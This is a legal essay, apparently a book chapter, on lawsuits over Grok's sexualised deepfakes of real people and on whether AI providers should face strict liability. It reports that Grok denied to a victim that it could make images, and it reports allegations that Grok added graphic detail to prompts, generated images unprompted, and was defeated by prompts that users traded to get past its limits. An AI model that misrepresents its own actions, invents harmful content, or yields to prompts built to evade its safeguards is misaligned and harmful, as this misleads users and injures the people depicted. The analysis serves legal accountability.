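On 8 January xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, and Grok answered other users' requests with a link to the subscription page. On 15 January xAI announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Reuters tested Grok in early February and still got sexualised images, even after warning that the people shown had not consented, according to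 Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans. The European Union had also opened formal proceedings and 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.

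Users asked for most of these images, so in most cases somebody intended the harm. The lawsuits concern whether the provider is also liable when nobody can show that it intended any particular image.

### Eleven claims over one photograph

Jane Doe, who lives in South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She alleges that X at first refused to remove it, that it stayed up for three days without a label, and that more than a hundred people saw it. She lost about five hours' pay dealing with it. On 23 January she sued xAI in the federal court in San José on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok had depicted in this way.

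A bikini picture shows none of the body parts that the Take It Down Act lists, so Doe relies on older and more general law:

| Claim | Fault required | Doe's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | None, in theory | Product law mainly compensates physical injury |
| Defective manufacture | None | Grok seems to have worked as designed |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Her harm is mostly distress |
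| Public nuisance | At least carelessness, perhaps actual knowledge of the hazard | She must show interference with a right the whole public shares |
| Appropriation of likeness | None: a mistake is no defence | xAI must have gained from using her likeness |
| California's right of publicity | Knowing use | xAI must have used her likeness to advertise or sell |
| Defamation | Negligence, if she is a private person | Viewers must have taken the picture as real |
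| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Intent or recklessness | The conduct must be outrageous and, usually, directed at her |
| Intrusion into private affairs | Intent to intrude | She had posted the original herself |
| Privacy under California's constitution | No fixed state of mind | The invasion must be serious |
| Unfair competition | None | She cannot get damages |

Doe's negligence and design claims depend on the same evidence. She lists safeguards that she says are standard in the industry: removing sexual material from the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the system before release, blocking suspicious prompts, instructing the model not to make deepfakes, and checking each picture before anyone sees it. xAI's published instructions for Grok placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed some. Doe claims that nearly every one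 of these safeguards would have prevented the deepfakes altogether, which is surely too strong. But even an imperfect filter that blocks requests to undress strangers in public replies could have stopped the deepfakes of her.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) said in a January letter that xAI's earlier stand-alone app had made it harder to use photographs of real people. If that is right, xAI already had a safer design and abandoned it when it brought image editing to X. This may help her more than comparisons with competitors.

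Her argument about industry standards is weaker. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. By July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused the prompt "put her in a bikini". These refusals show that a safeguard is feasible, but xAI can argue that its competitors had the same weakness when Doe's picture appeared. A court could still find the whole industry careless, as the court did with the tug owners who had no radios.

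The claims that require knowledge or recklessness depend heavily on when Grok made the image. It made Doe's picture ten days after xAI opened the feature to everyone and five days before the first restriction. Doe can point to earlier warnings, such as the press tests of "Spicy" mode in August 2025 and a post by an employee that July saying xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. A woman whose picture appeared on 9 January would have a much stronger case, because by then xAI had responded to the outcry by limiting the feature to subscribers, and researchers estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 such images an hour.

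The same timing creates a problem for Doe's publicity claim. She argues that xAI used women's likenesses to sell subscriptions, but Grok edited her photograph while the feature was still free. She responds that the free period worked as a trial that enticed people to pay later. This is a plausible description of the business, but a court may well want a closer link between her picture and a sale.

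Doe reported the picture to X several times a day during the three days it stayed online, which may help her prove knowledge for that period. But her claim is against xAI, so she would have to show that the reports reached people there who could act. She also complained to Grok, which denied that it could make images and then apologised. Telling the chatbot probably does not count as notifying the company, for the same reason that the chatbot's knowledge does not count as the company's.

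Unfair competition is the clearest example of a claim that requires no proof of fault but offers a weaker remedy. Doe pleads that California's statute "imposes strict liability", which is broadly correct. But private claimants must have lost money or property, and they can get only an order to stop and the return of money the defendant took from them. Doe's unpaid hours might count as such a loss, but xAI did not receive the money. She also alleges that xAI acted unlawfully by breaking the right-of-publicity statute. That part of the claim does require proof of knowing use, because she has to prove that xAI broke that statute.

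### A dispute about where to sue

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of these claims by early December 2026. The rulings so far concern the use of pseudonyms and where the cases should be heard. There are now four claimants, including a man whose shirtless photograph Grok altered. On 30 July, Judge P. Casey Pitts allowed them to keep using pseudonyms, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

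xAI also asked Pitts to send the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* explains that X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. xAI said that the three claimants who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not produced the sign-up screens, and that one claimant had opened his account in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes. In September Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

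Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has had less success. She sued in New York in January over nude pictures that she says Grok made of her, some showing her as a child. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused her an immediate order against the company and asked why the case should not go to Texas. In July, in what appears to be the same case, a New York judge declined to delay its transfer to Texas. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), xAI has also sued her in Texas, alleging that she broke its terms by suing in New York, which she calls "jurisdictional bullying".

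These disputes do not decide who is at fault, but they affect which victims can afford to get a ruling on it. A victim who has an account with the provider may have to argue for months about the terms she clicked to accept. The fourth claimant in San José, who says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, is in a better position because she is not alleged to be an X user.

### The minors' class action

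Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in the same federal district in March 2026. They allege that a man used an app built on xAI's technology to turn their photographs into sexual abuse images, which he traded online for sexual material of other children. In July two more claimants joined, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and the group added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Michigan Public quotes the amended allegation that the man's app relied on Stability AI's tools. The teenagers will therefore have to prove which company's model made their images, which may be difficult if the app could use more than one.

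Their two main federal claims require different degrees of fault. Masha's Law lets someone who was a victim of certain child-exploitation crimes "while a minor" claim either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. She doesn't need to show that anyone was convicted, but she must prove that the defendant committed one of the crimes. Those that cover altered images require the defendant to have knowingly produced or distributed them. After *X-Citement Video*, a court would expect proof that xAI knew what kind of image it was producing. The claimant from Wyoming may also have difficulty showing that she was a victim while a minor. She is in her twenties, and her stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images from one photograph taken when she was about 11.

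Fault is easier to prove under the federal trafficking statute, which covers a company that knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture if the company should have known that the venture engaged in trafficking. Congress has also removed Section 230's protection from some trafficking claims. But sex trafficking involves a commercial sex act, and nobody made these girls perform one. Their lawyers can argue that abusers treat the images as currency, though a court would have to read the statute very broadly to cover an altered school photograph.

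Lieff Cabraser alleges that xAI instructed Grok to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". If so, someone at xAI considered requests that might involve children and chose a lenient rule. That would be good evidence of recklessness, but it would not prove that anyone knew of a particular image.

The Wyoming case may come closer. In February, after the stepfather asked for an image of a gang rape, xAI sent one report about him to the US clearing house for child abuse material. According to the complaint, the company left out the images and his IP address, even though officials asked for the address several times. By sending the report, xAI showed that it had identified at least one of his requests as abusive. If it let him continue, it would struggle to argue that it did not know what he was using Grok for.

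Stability AI's position is different because anyone can download its models and run them privately. It generally cannot see what users ask for, and they can remove its restrictions. The claim that it knowingly produced these images is therefore weak, and the claimants' better argument is defective design. In 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Researchers found that a later version produced a higher share of sexual content. The company had therefore already built the safer design that the risk-utility test requires. Version 2 was much less popular, so Stability AI can say that the filter made the product less useful. The claimants' lawyer, Annika Martin, argues instead that the company gave up a working safeguard for profit. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong".

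The claimants also plead negligence and public nuisance. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of the claims is legally sound.

### A British claim about who made the pictures

Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, is suing xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users had Grok make sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform before a sexual assault. She argues that the way xAI designed and trained Grok made this possible. Claims Journal describes the case as one of the first to test liability for the design of an AI system.

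xAI's defence, dated 29 October 2026, contains two main arguments. It says that it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video, and that sensible viewers would recognise the rest as fictitious and implausible. On that basis, Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also denies breaching her data protection rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

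In *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006), the English Court of Appeal said that a privacy claim depends on whether the information is private, not whether it is true. A realistic nude can humiliate someone even in front of people who know that it is fake. Still, an invented picture does not reveal anything about the woman's real body or life, which gives some force to the argument that it does not invade her privacy. That argument seems stronger for an absurd scene than for an edit that keeps her face and changes only her clothes.

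Asato faces a further difficulty because the claim requires misuse by the defendant. In *Warren v. DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court rejected such a claim against a retailer after hackers stole its customers' data, because the retailer had only failed to prevent the theft. xAI could compare itself to that retailer and blame its users, but the comparison is weak where Grok itself generated and posted the image.

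xAI's point about prompts does not settle the data protection claim either. The law places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and more than one party can do so. A user chooses the person and the pose. xAI chose to offer a tool that edits photographs of real people, and decided what it would refuse.

According to Asato's summary of the defence, xAI admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. If her summary is accurate, xAI's system added content that no user requested, which makes it much harder to treat the users as the only authors. Some of the images would also be examples of pattern (b), in which the system adds harmful content of its own.

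She wants a court order requiring xAI to take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI denies that she is entitled to one. A court might hesitate to demand a result that no filter can guarantee, although blocking edits of one named and widely photographed person is much easier than blocking them for everybody.

### The states and xAI's promises

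Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these were the first lawsuits by American states over the images. New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk personally. All three states rely on their consumer-protection statutes, which forbid deceptive business practices and, in some states, unfair ones.

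These laws avoid the problem of intent because the violation is a company's false statement to the public. A state can use the images Grok produced as evidence that a statement such as "Grok no longer does this" was false. It does not have to identify the user who requested an image, or show that anyone at xAI wanted it.

Virginia alleges that xAI falsely claimed to have safeguards and enforce them, according to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The state calls the January statements about preventing edits of real people misleading, because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded prompts that defeated the limits, and that the companies did not promptly close the gaps.

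Fault still has some role. Virginia's supreme court held in *Owens v. DRS Automotive Fantomworks* (2014) that a claimant need not always prove that a misrepresentation was made knowingly. New Mexico's statute covers statements "knowingly made", but the state's courts also apply it to statements that the speaker could have discovered were false with reasonable diligence. Penalties require a wilful violation, and Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each one and New Mexico for $5,000. In Oregon, however, a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct broke the law, which is closer to negligence than to the ordinary meaning of "wilful".

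xAI replies that it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the individuals who do this should face prosecution. In July it sued a man whom it accuses of making child abuse material with Grok. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that xAI wanted the images. It is a poor answer to the charge that it misdescribed its safeguards, since a user's wrongdoing does not make the company's statement true. The exact wording will matter more. The January promise to stop the edits concerned the Grok account on X, so xAI can argue that it never covered the separate app and website.

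The states also have to reconcile two parts of their case. They say xAI advertised a "spicy" mode that competitors would not offer, and that it misled people into thinking Grok was safe. Someone who has read the advertisement has little reason to be surprised by nudity. The states can answer that a customer may expect nude pictures of invented people and still believe that Grok will not make nude pictures of real people.

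New Mexico makes the strongest allegations about what the defendants knew. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports the state's claim that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, adds that Grok allegedly did so "even unprompted". If the state can prove that Grok made images unprompted, xAI could not blame users for them. The dates of the warnings will be important, because a warning in February 2026 would not show what the company knew in December.

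These suits are too recent for any court to have ruled on them. Much of the money at stake depends on what counts as one violation. If Virginia proves two false announcements and the court counts each as one violation, the maximum penalty is $5,000. If the court instead counts one violation for each Virginian who used Grok after a false assurance, 10,000 users would bring the maximum to $25 million. Penalties normally go to the state, so victims may receive nothing from them. The states also want orders that would force the companies to change their conduct.

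A state can more easily sue a company for deception if the company has made specific claims about safety. If it has made none, the state would have to argue that releasing the tool without safeguards was itself unfair. New Mexico's law leaves some room for that argument, while Virginia's mainly lists deceptive practices.

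## The case for and against strict liability

In the earlier negligence example, a chatbot's false accusations were expected to cause $10 million of harm a year, and a $4 million filter cut that to $3 million. The remaining 300 or so victims had to bear that loss themselves. Strict liability would make the provider pay them. English libel law and Minnesota's nudification ban already impose liability without proof of fault, and some scholars and legislators want a broader rule of this kind for AI.

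### The proposals

American courts impose strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities covers uncommon activities that create a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when people are careful, according to the definition quoted in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Weil, a law professor concerned mainly with catastrophes, would also change other rules. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.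 Both measures would need legislation.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 defence of negligence law, doubts that courts would apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and the current restatement of American tort law excludes any activity in common use. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the common-use exclusion is a mistake. But even without that exclusion, the doctrine would rarely help victims of false accusations and fake nudes, because their harm is not physical.

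Other scholars, including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, build on the rule that an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. Under their approach, a company would be liable for what its AI system did if the same conduct by a person would be a civil wrong, even if the company had built the system carefully. A court would therefore have to judge the system's conduct. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model whose output describes a poisonous mushroom as edible. If the model fabricated the answer, a court might call it negligent, as it would a professional who made something up. If the answer came from a faulty database that the developer had attached, the model's conduct may have been reasonable, and the developer would then not be liable under this theory even though it had chosen the database.

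Rhode Island's legislature has considered bills that combine this idea with strict liability. The 2025 versions, House bill 5224 and Senate bill 358, would have made developers strictly liable to non-users. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* quotes Senator Victoria Gu as saying the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms". Neither version became law. FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) shows that in March 2025 a Senate committee recommended holding the Senate bill for further study. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version, House bill 8052, on 27 February 2026. It does not appear to have passed by early December.

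Under the new text, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a developer would have to pay "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if two conditions were met:

- the system caused the injury by conduct that would have been negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it;
- neither the user nor anyone who modified the system had intended that conduct or brought it about through negligence.

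If the wrong requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind a person would have had when acting the same way. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind. This would remove the main obstacle for the councillor whom an image app depicted nude. A person who was asked to draw her opening a library, but drew and posted a realistic nude instead, would almost certainly have meant to do it. The bill would not help Jane Doe, whose photograph Grok altered at a user's request, because that user wanted the picture. Nor would it help the lawyer whom a chatbot falsely accused of theft, because it excludes defamation.

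The bill is less strict than it sounds, because a developer has an absolute defence if its model met the standard of care that applies to humans who do the same job. The earlier House text (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025) allowed this defence only against strict liability, but the 2026 text extends it to liability "under the common law or existing statutes". A developer that had carelessly left out an inexpensive filter could therefore defeat an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its model did no worse than a careful person, so some victims would be better off without the bill.

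*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The victim would sue a single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it, and the operator could then recover money from others who contributed to the harm. Parliament asked for a similar law in 2020, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that led to economic loss. The Commission proposed other legislation instead. The AI Act's high-risk list mostly covers uses such as hiring and education, so Bertolini's rule would not normally apply to a general chatbot or image app.

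A compensation fund would pay victims without a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament called for one to cover cases in which nobody could identify a liable party, and Jin Yoshikawa has proposed public no-fault insurance to replace most lawsuits over injuries caused by AI. A fund could help someone like Scott Shambaugh, who was attacked by an AI agent with an anonymous operator, but Yoshikawa's plan would have to cover more than personal injuries to help him. A fund gives providers little reason to improve unless the worst ones pay more into it, and it would not give a falsely accused person a court's finding that the accusation is untrue.

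### Shavell's argument about how much people do

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the best-known economic argument for strict liability. Under negligence law, a careful driver does not have to pay if he hits a pedestrian. He therefore has a reason to drive carefully but no reason to drive less, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take a trip only when it was worth more to him than the harm it could be expected to cause.

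In a business, the same thing happens through prices. Careful taxi firms that do not pay for accidents can leave the cost out of their fares, so people take too many taxis. Shavell notes that this matters less when the victims are customers who understand the risk. Diners who know that restaurant food occasionally makes people ill will consider that when deciding whether to eat out. The lawyer and the councillor are more like pedestrians hit by a taxi, since they may never have used the system that harmed them. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for them than for a well-informed user.

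Shavell also recognises that victims can affect how many accidents happen. Full compensation gives pedestrians no reason to walk less, and no rule based only on care and harm gives both sides the right incentive. For victims of fake nudes, the comparable activities are posting photographs and holding public office. Few people would want women to do less of either, so this complication hardly weakens the case for making providers pay.

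Suppose the provider in the filter example makes a profit of $2 million a year after paying for the filter. The result depends on whether the product also benefits people in ways the provider cannot charge for:

| | No other benefit | Users gain a further $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after the filter | $2 million | $2 million |
| Benefit the provider cannot charge for | None | $5 million |
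| Harm that remains | $3 million | $3 million |
| Overall effect of the product | Loses $1 million | Gains $4 million |
| Under negligence | It keeps running | It keeps running |
| Under strict liability | It closes | It closes |

Both rules give the provider a reason to buy the filter. Under strict liability, the filter costs $4 million and saves $7 million in damages. On these figures, Gilrein (2026), who testified against the Rhode Island bill for the industry group TechNet, was wrong to say that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures".

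A provider that is liable only for negligence does not pay for the remaining $3 million of harm and keeps its $2 million profit. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $1 million a year, so it closes the product. Closing is the right result if the profit is the product's only benefit. But if users also gain $5 million that the provider cannot collect, strict liability ends a product that does $4 million more good than harm.

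Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection because general-purpose models are especially likely to produce benefits that their developers cannot charge for. Shavell and Weil answer that governments should subsidise those benefits. In the example, a little over $1 million a year would keep the product running. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised provider would lose money on each risky answer and so have a reason to refuse. A subsidy could fix this only if it rewarded particular useful answers, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing that well.

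The table covers only keeping or withdrawing the whole product, but a provider can also remove the riskiest part. Suppose answers about private individuals earn $500,000 of the profit and cause $2.5 million of the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the provider would stop giving those answers and keep the rest of the product, which earns $1.5 million and causes $500,000 of harm. Whether this is an improvement depends on what users lose. A homeowner might benefit greatly from learning that a builder has a fraud conviction. Almost nobody has a good reason to want a tool that makes nude images of strangers, so lost benefits are a much weaker objection to strict liability for sexual images.

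The example also assumes that every victim sues. Many people never find out what a chatbot told somebody else about them. If only 30 of the 300 sued and won $10,000 each, the provider would pay $300,000 and keep operating. Strict liability might then reduce false accusations less than its supporters hope, and its critics might be overestimating how many products it would close.

### Proof, cost and insurance

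Weil also argues that victims will often be unable to prove negligence. A victim who shows that a company skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented her injury, and nobody can trace that through the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can judge a developer by its policies, error rates and release decisions without looking inside the model, just as they judge human mistakes without understanding the brain. Courts have also relaxed the requirement to prove causation where the normal rule would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. For example, they often presume that a consumer would have followed a warning that the manufacturer failed to give.

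That answer depends on judges being willing to relax the rules. Otherwise, victims will still lose whenever the missing filter would have stopped fewer than half of the false accusations. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that a precaution would have prevented the harm, but still has to show which company's system produced the output.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. Weil says that courts cannot identify a missing precaution if nobody knows how to prevent the behaviour. Ramakrishnan points to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. *Walters* partly supports Weil, because the Georgia court rejected the idea that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT merely because it knew the model would make false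 statements. But a court might well decide differently about a model that often did something much worse.

Another argument for strict liability is that providers can spread the cost. Losing $10,000 could seriously harm one victim, whereas $3 million shared among a million subscribers is $3 each. Bertolini likewise favours turning an uncertain risk into a cost that companies can insure and include in their prices. Spreading the cost works less well when the product is free or the company has little money.

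A company that cannot pay full damages may also have less reason to be careful under strict liability. If it has only $5 million, it would go bankrupt whether it paid $10 million in damages or bought the filter and paid $3 million. Under negligence, it could avoid bankruptcy by buying the filter. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about disasters that could bankrupt even the largest developers. False accusations and fake nudes mostly cause smaller, separate harms, and a large provider could afford the damages if awards reflected actual losses.

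Fixed awards could still be ruinous. Suppose the federal claim over intimate images applied to AI output without proof of fault. If only 1 per cent of the 1.8 million sexualised images that Grok posted qualified, awards of $150,000 each would total $2.7 billion. The potential size of the total is a good reason to cap it or to limit awards to victims' actual losses, but not necessarily a reason to require fault.

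Compulsory insurance could protect victims of small companies, and insurers could charge more to providers without filters. But insurers may exclude a risk that they cannot price. Ramakrishnan notes that general-purpose models can cause harm in so many ways that developers may struggle to get coverage. If the law required insurance that nobody sold, it would in effect ban the product. Without such a requirement, a victim whose harm was excluded could recover only what the provider itself had. False accusations and fake nudes should be easier to insure than catastrophes, since they happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. Insurers would still worry that one faulty update could produce thousands of claims at once.

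### Open models and refused requests

Strict liability is a poor fit when the developer no longer controls the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model for medical diagnosis and harms a patient, and sees no good reason to make the original developer pay. The Rhode Island bill would protect the developer in that case because the university's negligence caused the injury. But the bill defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or adjusts an existing one with new data. A volunteer who improved a free model and put it online could be strictly liable for its output and would have no customers to share the cost.

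Treating a developer like an employer can excuse it too easily, because a model that somebody has downloaded no longer works for the company that made it. If the model then falsely calls a man a convicted arsonist, the developer would not be liable as an employer, even if it had taken no care. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence here because a court can ask whether releasing the model in that way was reasonable. He also warns that strict liability could encourage companies to release models openly to escape claims, since a downloaded model may leave no logs and a victim may be unable to prove which company's model harmed her. Under negligence law, a needlessly risky release would at least count against the company.

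Providers might also refuse lawful requests. If a provider had to pay whenever someone misused accurate information about safe doses of a medicine, it would have a strong reason to stop giving that information. A narrower rule could reduce this problem by covering only output that wrongs someone in itself, such as a false accusation or a nude of a real person. Under that rule, the provider would have no reason to withhold the dose information. It might still block true statements about crimes, because its filter could not always separate them from false ones.

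### What the First Amendment allows

American law largely rules out strict liability for false accusations because of this concern about true statements. *Gertz* requires fault when an accusation concerns a public matter, as an accusation that a lawyer stole from clients very likely would. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state may impose liability without fault when the matter is purely private. The Rhode Island bill avoids conflict with *Gertz* by excluding defamation.

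Sexual images of private people may be different, because suppressing a realistic fake nude of a private woman carries little risk of hiding true information that the public needs. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court said that restricting speech on purely private matters raises fewer constitutional concerns. The Illinois Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2019 to uphold the state's law on private sexual images.

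But that law punishes only intentional sharing, so the ruling does not show that strict liability would survive. A provider facing strict liability might also block lawful pictures, such as satirical images of politicians or nudes of consenting adults. A law would have a better chance if it covered only realistic nudes of identifiable private people who had not consented, and imposed limited damages instead of a criminal penalty.

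### The directive that the European Commission withdrew

The European Union has also struggled to agree on new liability rules, even though the Commission's proposal was much milder than strict liability. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the September 2022 draft would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm, and would have created a presumption of causation that defendants could rebut. Victims would still have had to rely on national fault rules.

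To win damages for the clients she lost because of a chatbot's false accusation, a German lawyer would still have had to show that the provider had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court could then have presumed that the breach led to the accusation. Because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The new power to order disclosure would not have helped her.

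The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the draft AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have influenced the decision, but the draft was already at risk of failing. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* also mentions the technology industry's push for simpler rules. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

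Bertolini opposed the draft for a different reason, arguing in the study that its rules were complicated and gave victims little, so courts would have gone back to familiar national laws. Adopting the draft unchanged would have been even worse than withdrawing it, in Bertolini's view, because a weak directive could have blocked a better one. The draft's failure is therefore weak evidence of whether Europe would accept a simple strict liability rule, which the Commission never proposed.

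### Middle positions

Some proposals would help victims without making providers pay for every harmful output. They differ mainly in what the victim has to prove and in whether the first victim can recover:

| Rule | What the victim must show | Can the first victim recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed burden of proof | The system caused her harm | Yes, unless the provider proves that it took care |
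| Safe harbour for tested systems | The same, if the system lacks approval; otherwise negligence | Usually, if the system lacks approval |
| Liability only after notice | The provider received a complaint and the harm continued or recurred | No |
| Full strict liability | The system caused her harm | Yes |

Ramakrishnan would let a claimant reach a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the provider prove that it took reasonable care. The European Parliament's 2020 plan did much the same for systems that were not high-risk. Either version would help someone who cannot afford an expert or see the provider's records. But a provider with good evidence of its safety work would still win. OpenAI, for example, might have beaten Walters even if it had carried the burden of proof. Shifting that burden fully to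 the provider would probably be unconstitutional in American libel cases on public matters, because the Supreme Court said in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) that the claimant has to show fault, at least against a media defendant.

A safe harbour rewards companies for testing their systems, which could counter the incentive under negligence law to avoid tests whose results might help claimants. Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI systems that a specialist agency had not certified as safe. But how well this protects people depends on the agency's test. If the agency approved the chatbot with the $4 million filter, the remaining 300 victims would be no better off than under negligence. The agency would also have to decide how much a provider could change a model before it needed a new test.

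Making providers liable only after notice, as in Volokh's notice theory, burdens careful providers the least and is the easiest of these rules to reconcile with *Gertz*. But it does little for the councillor, because most of the damage may be done before she can complain, and it does nothing for people who never learn what a system generated about them.

A stricter version would make the provider pay for every repetition after a valid complaint, however hard it had tried to prevent it. For false accusations on public matters, *Gertz* would still require some fault. The rule would work better for sexual images, because after a woman complains, the provider can stop its tool from making realistic pictures of her.
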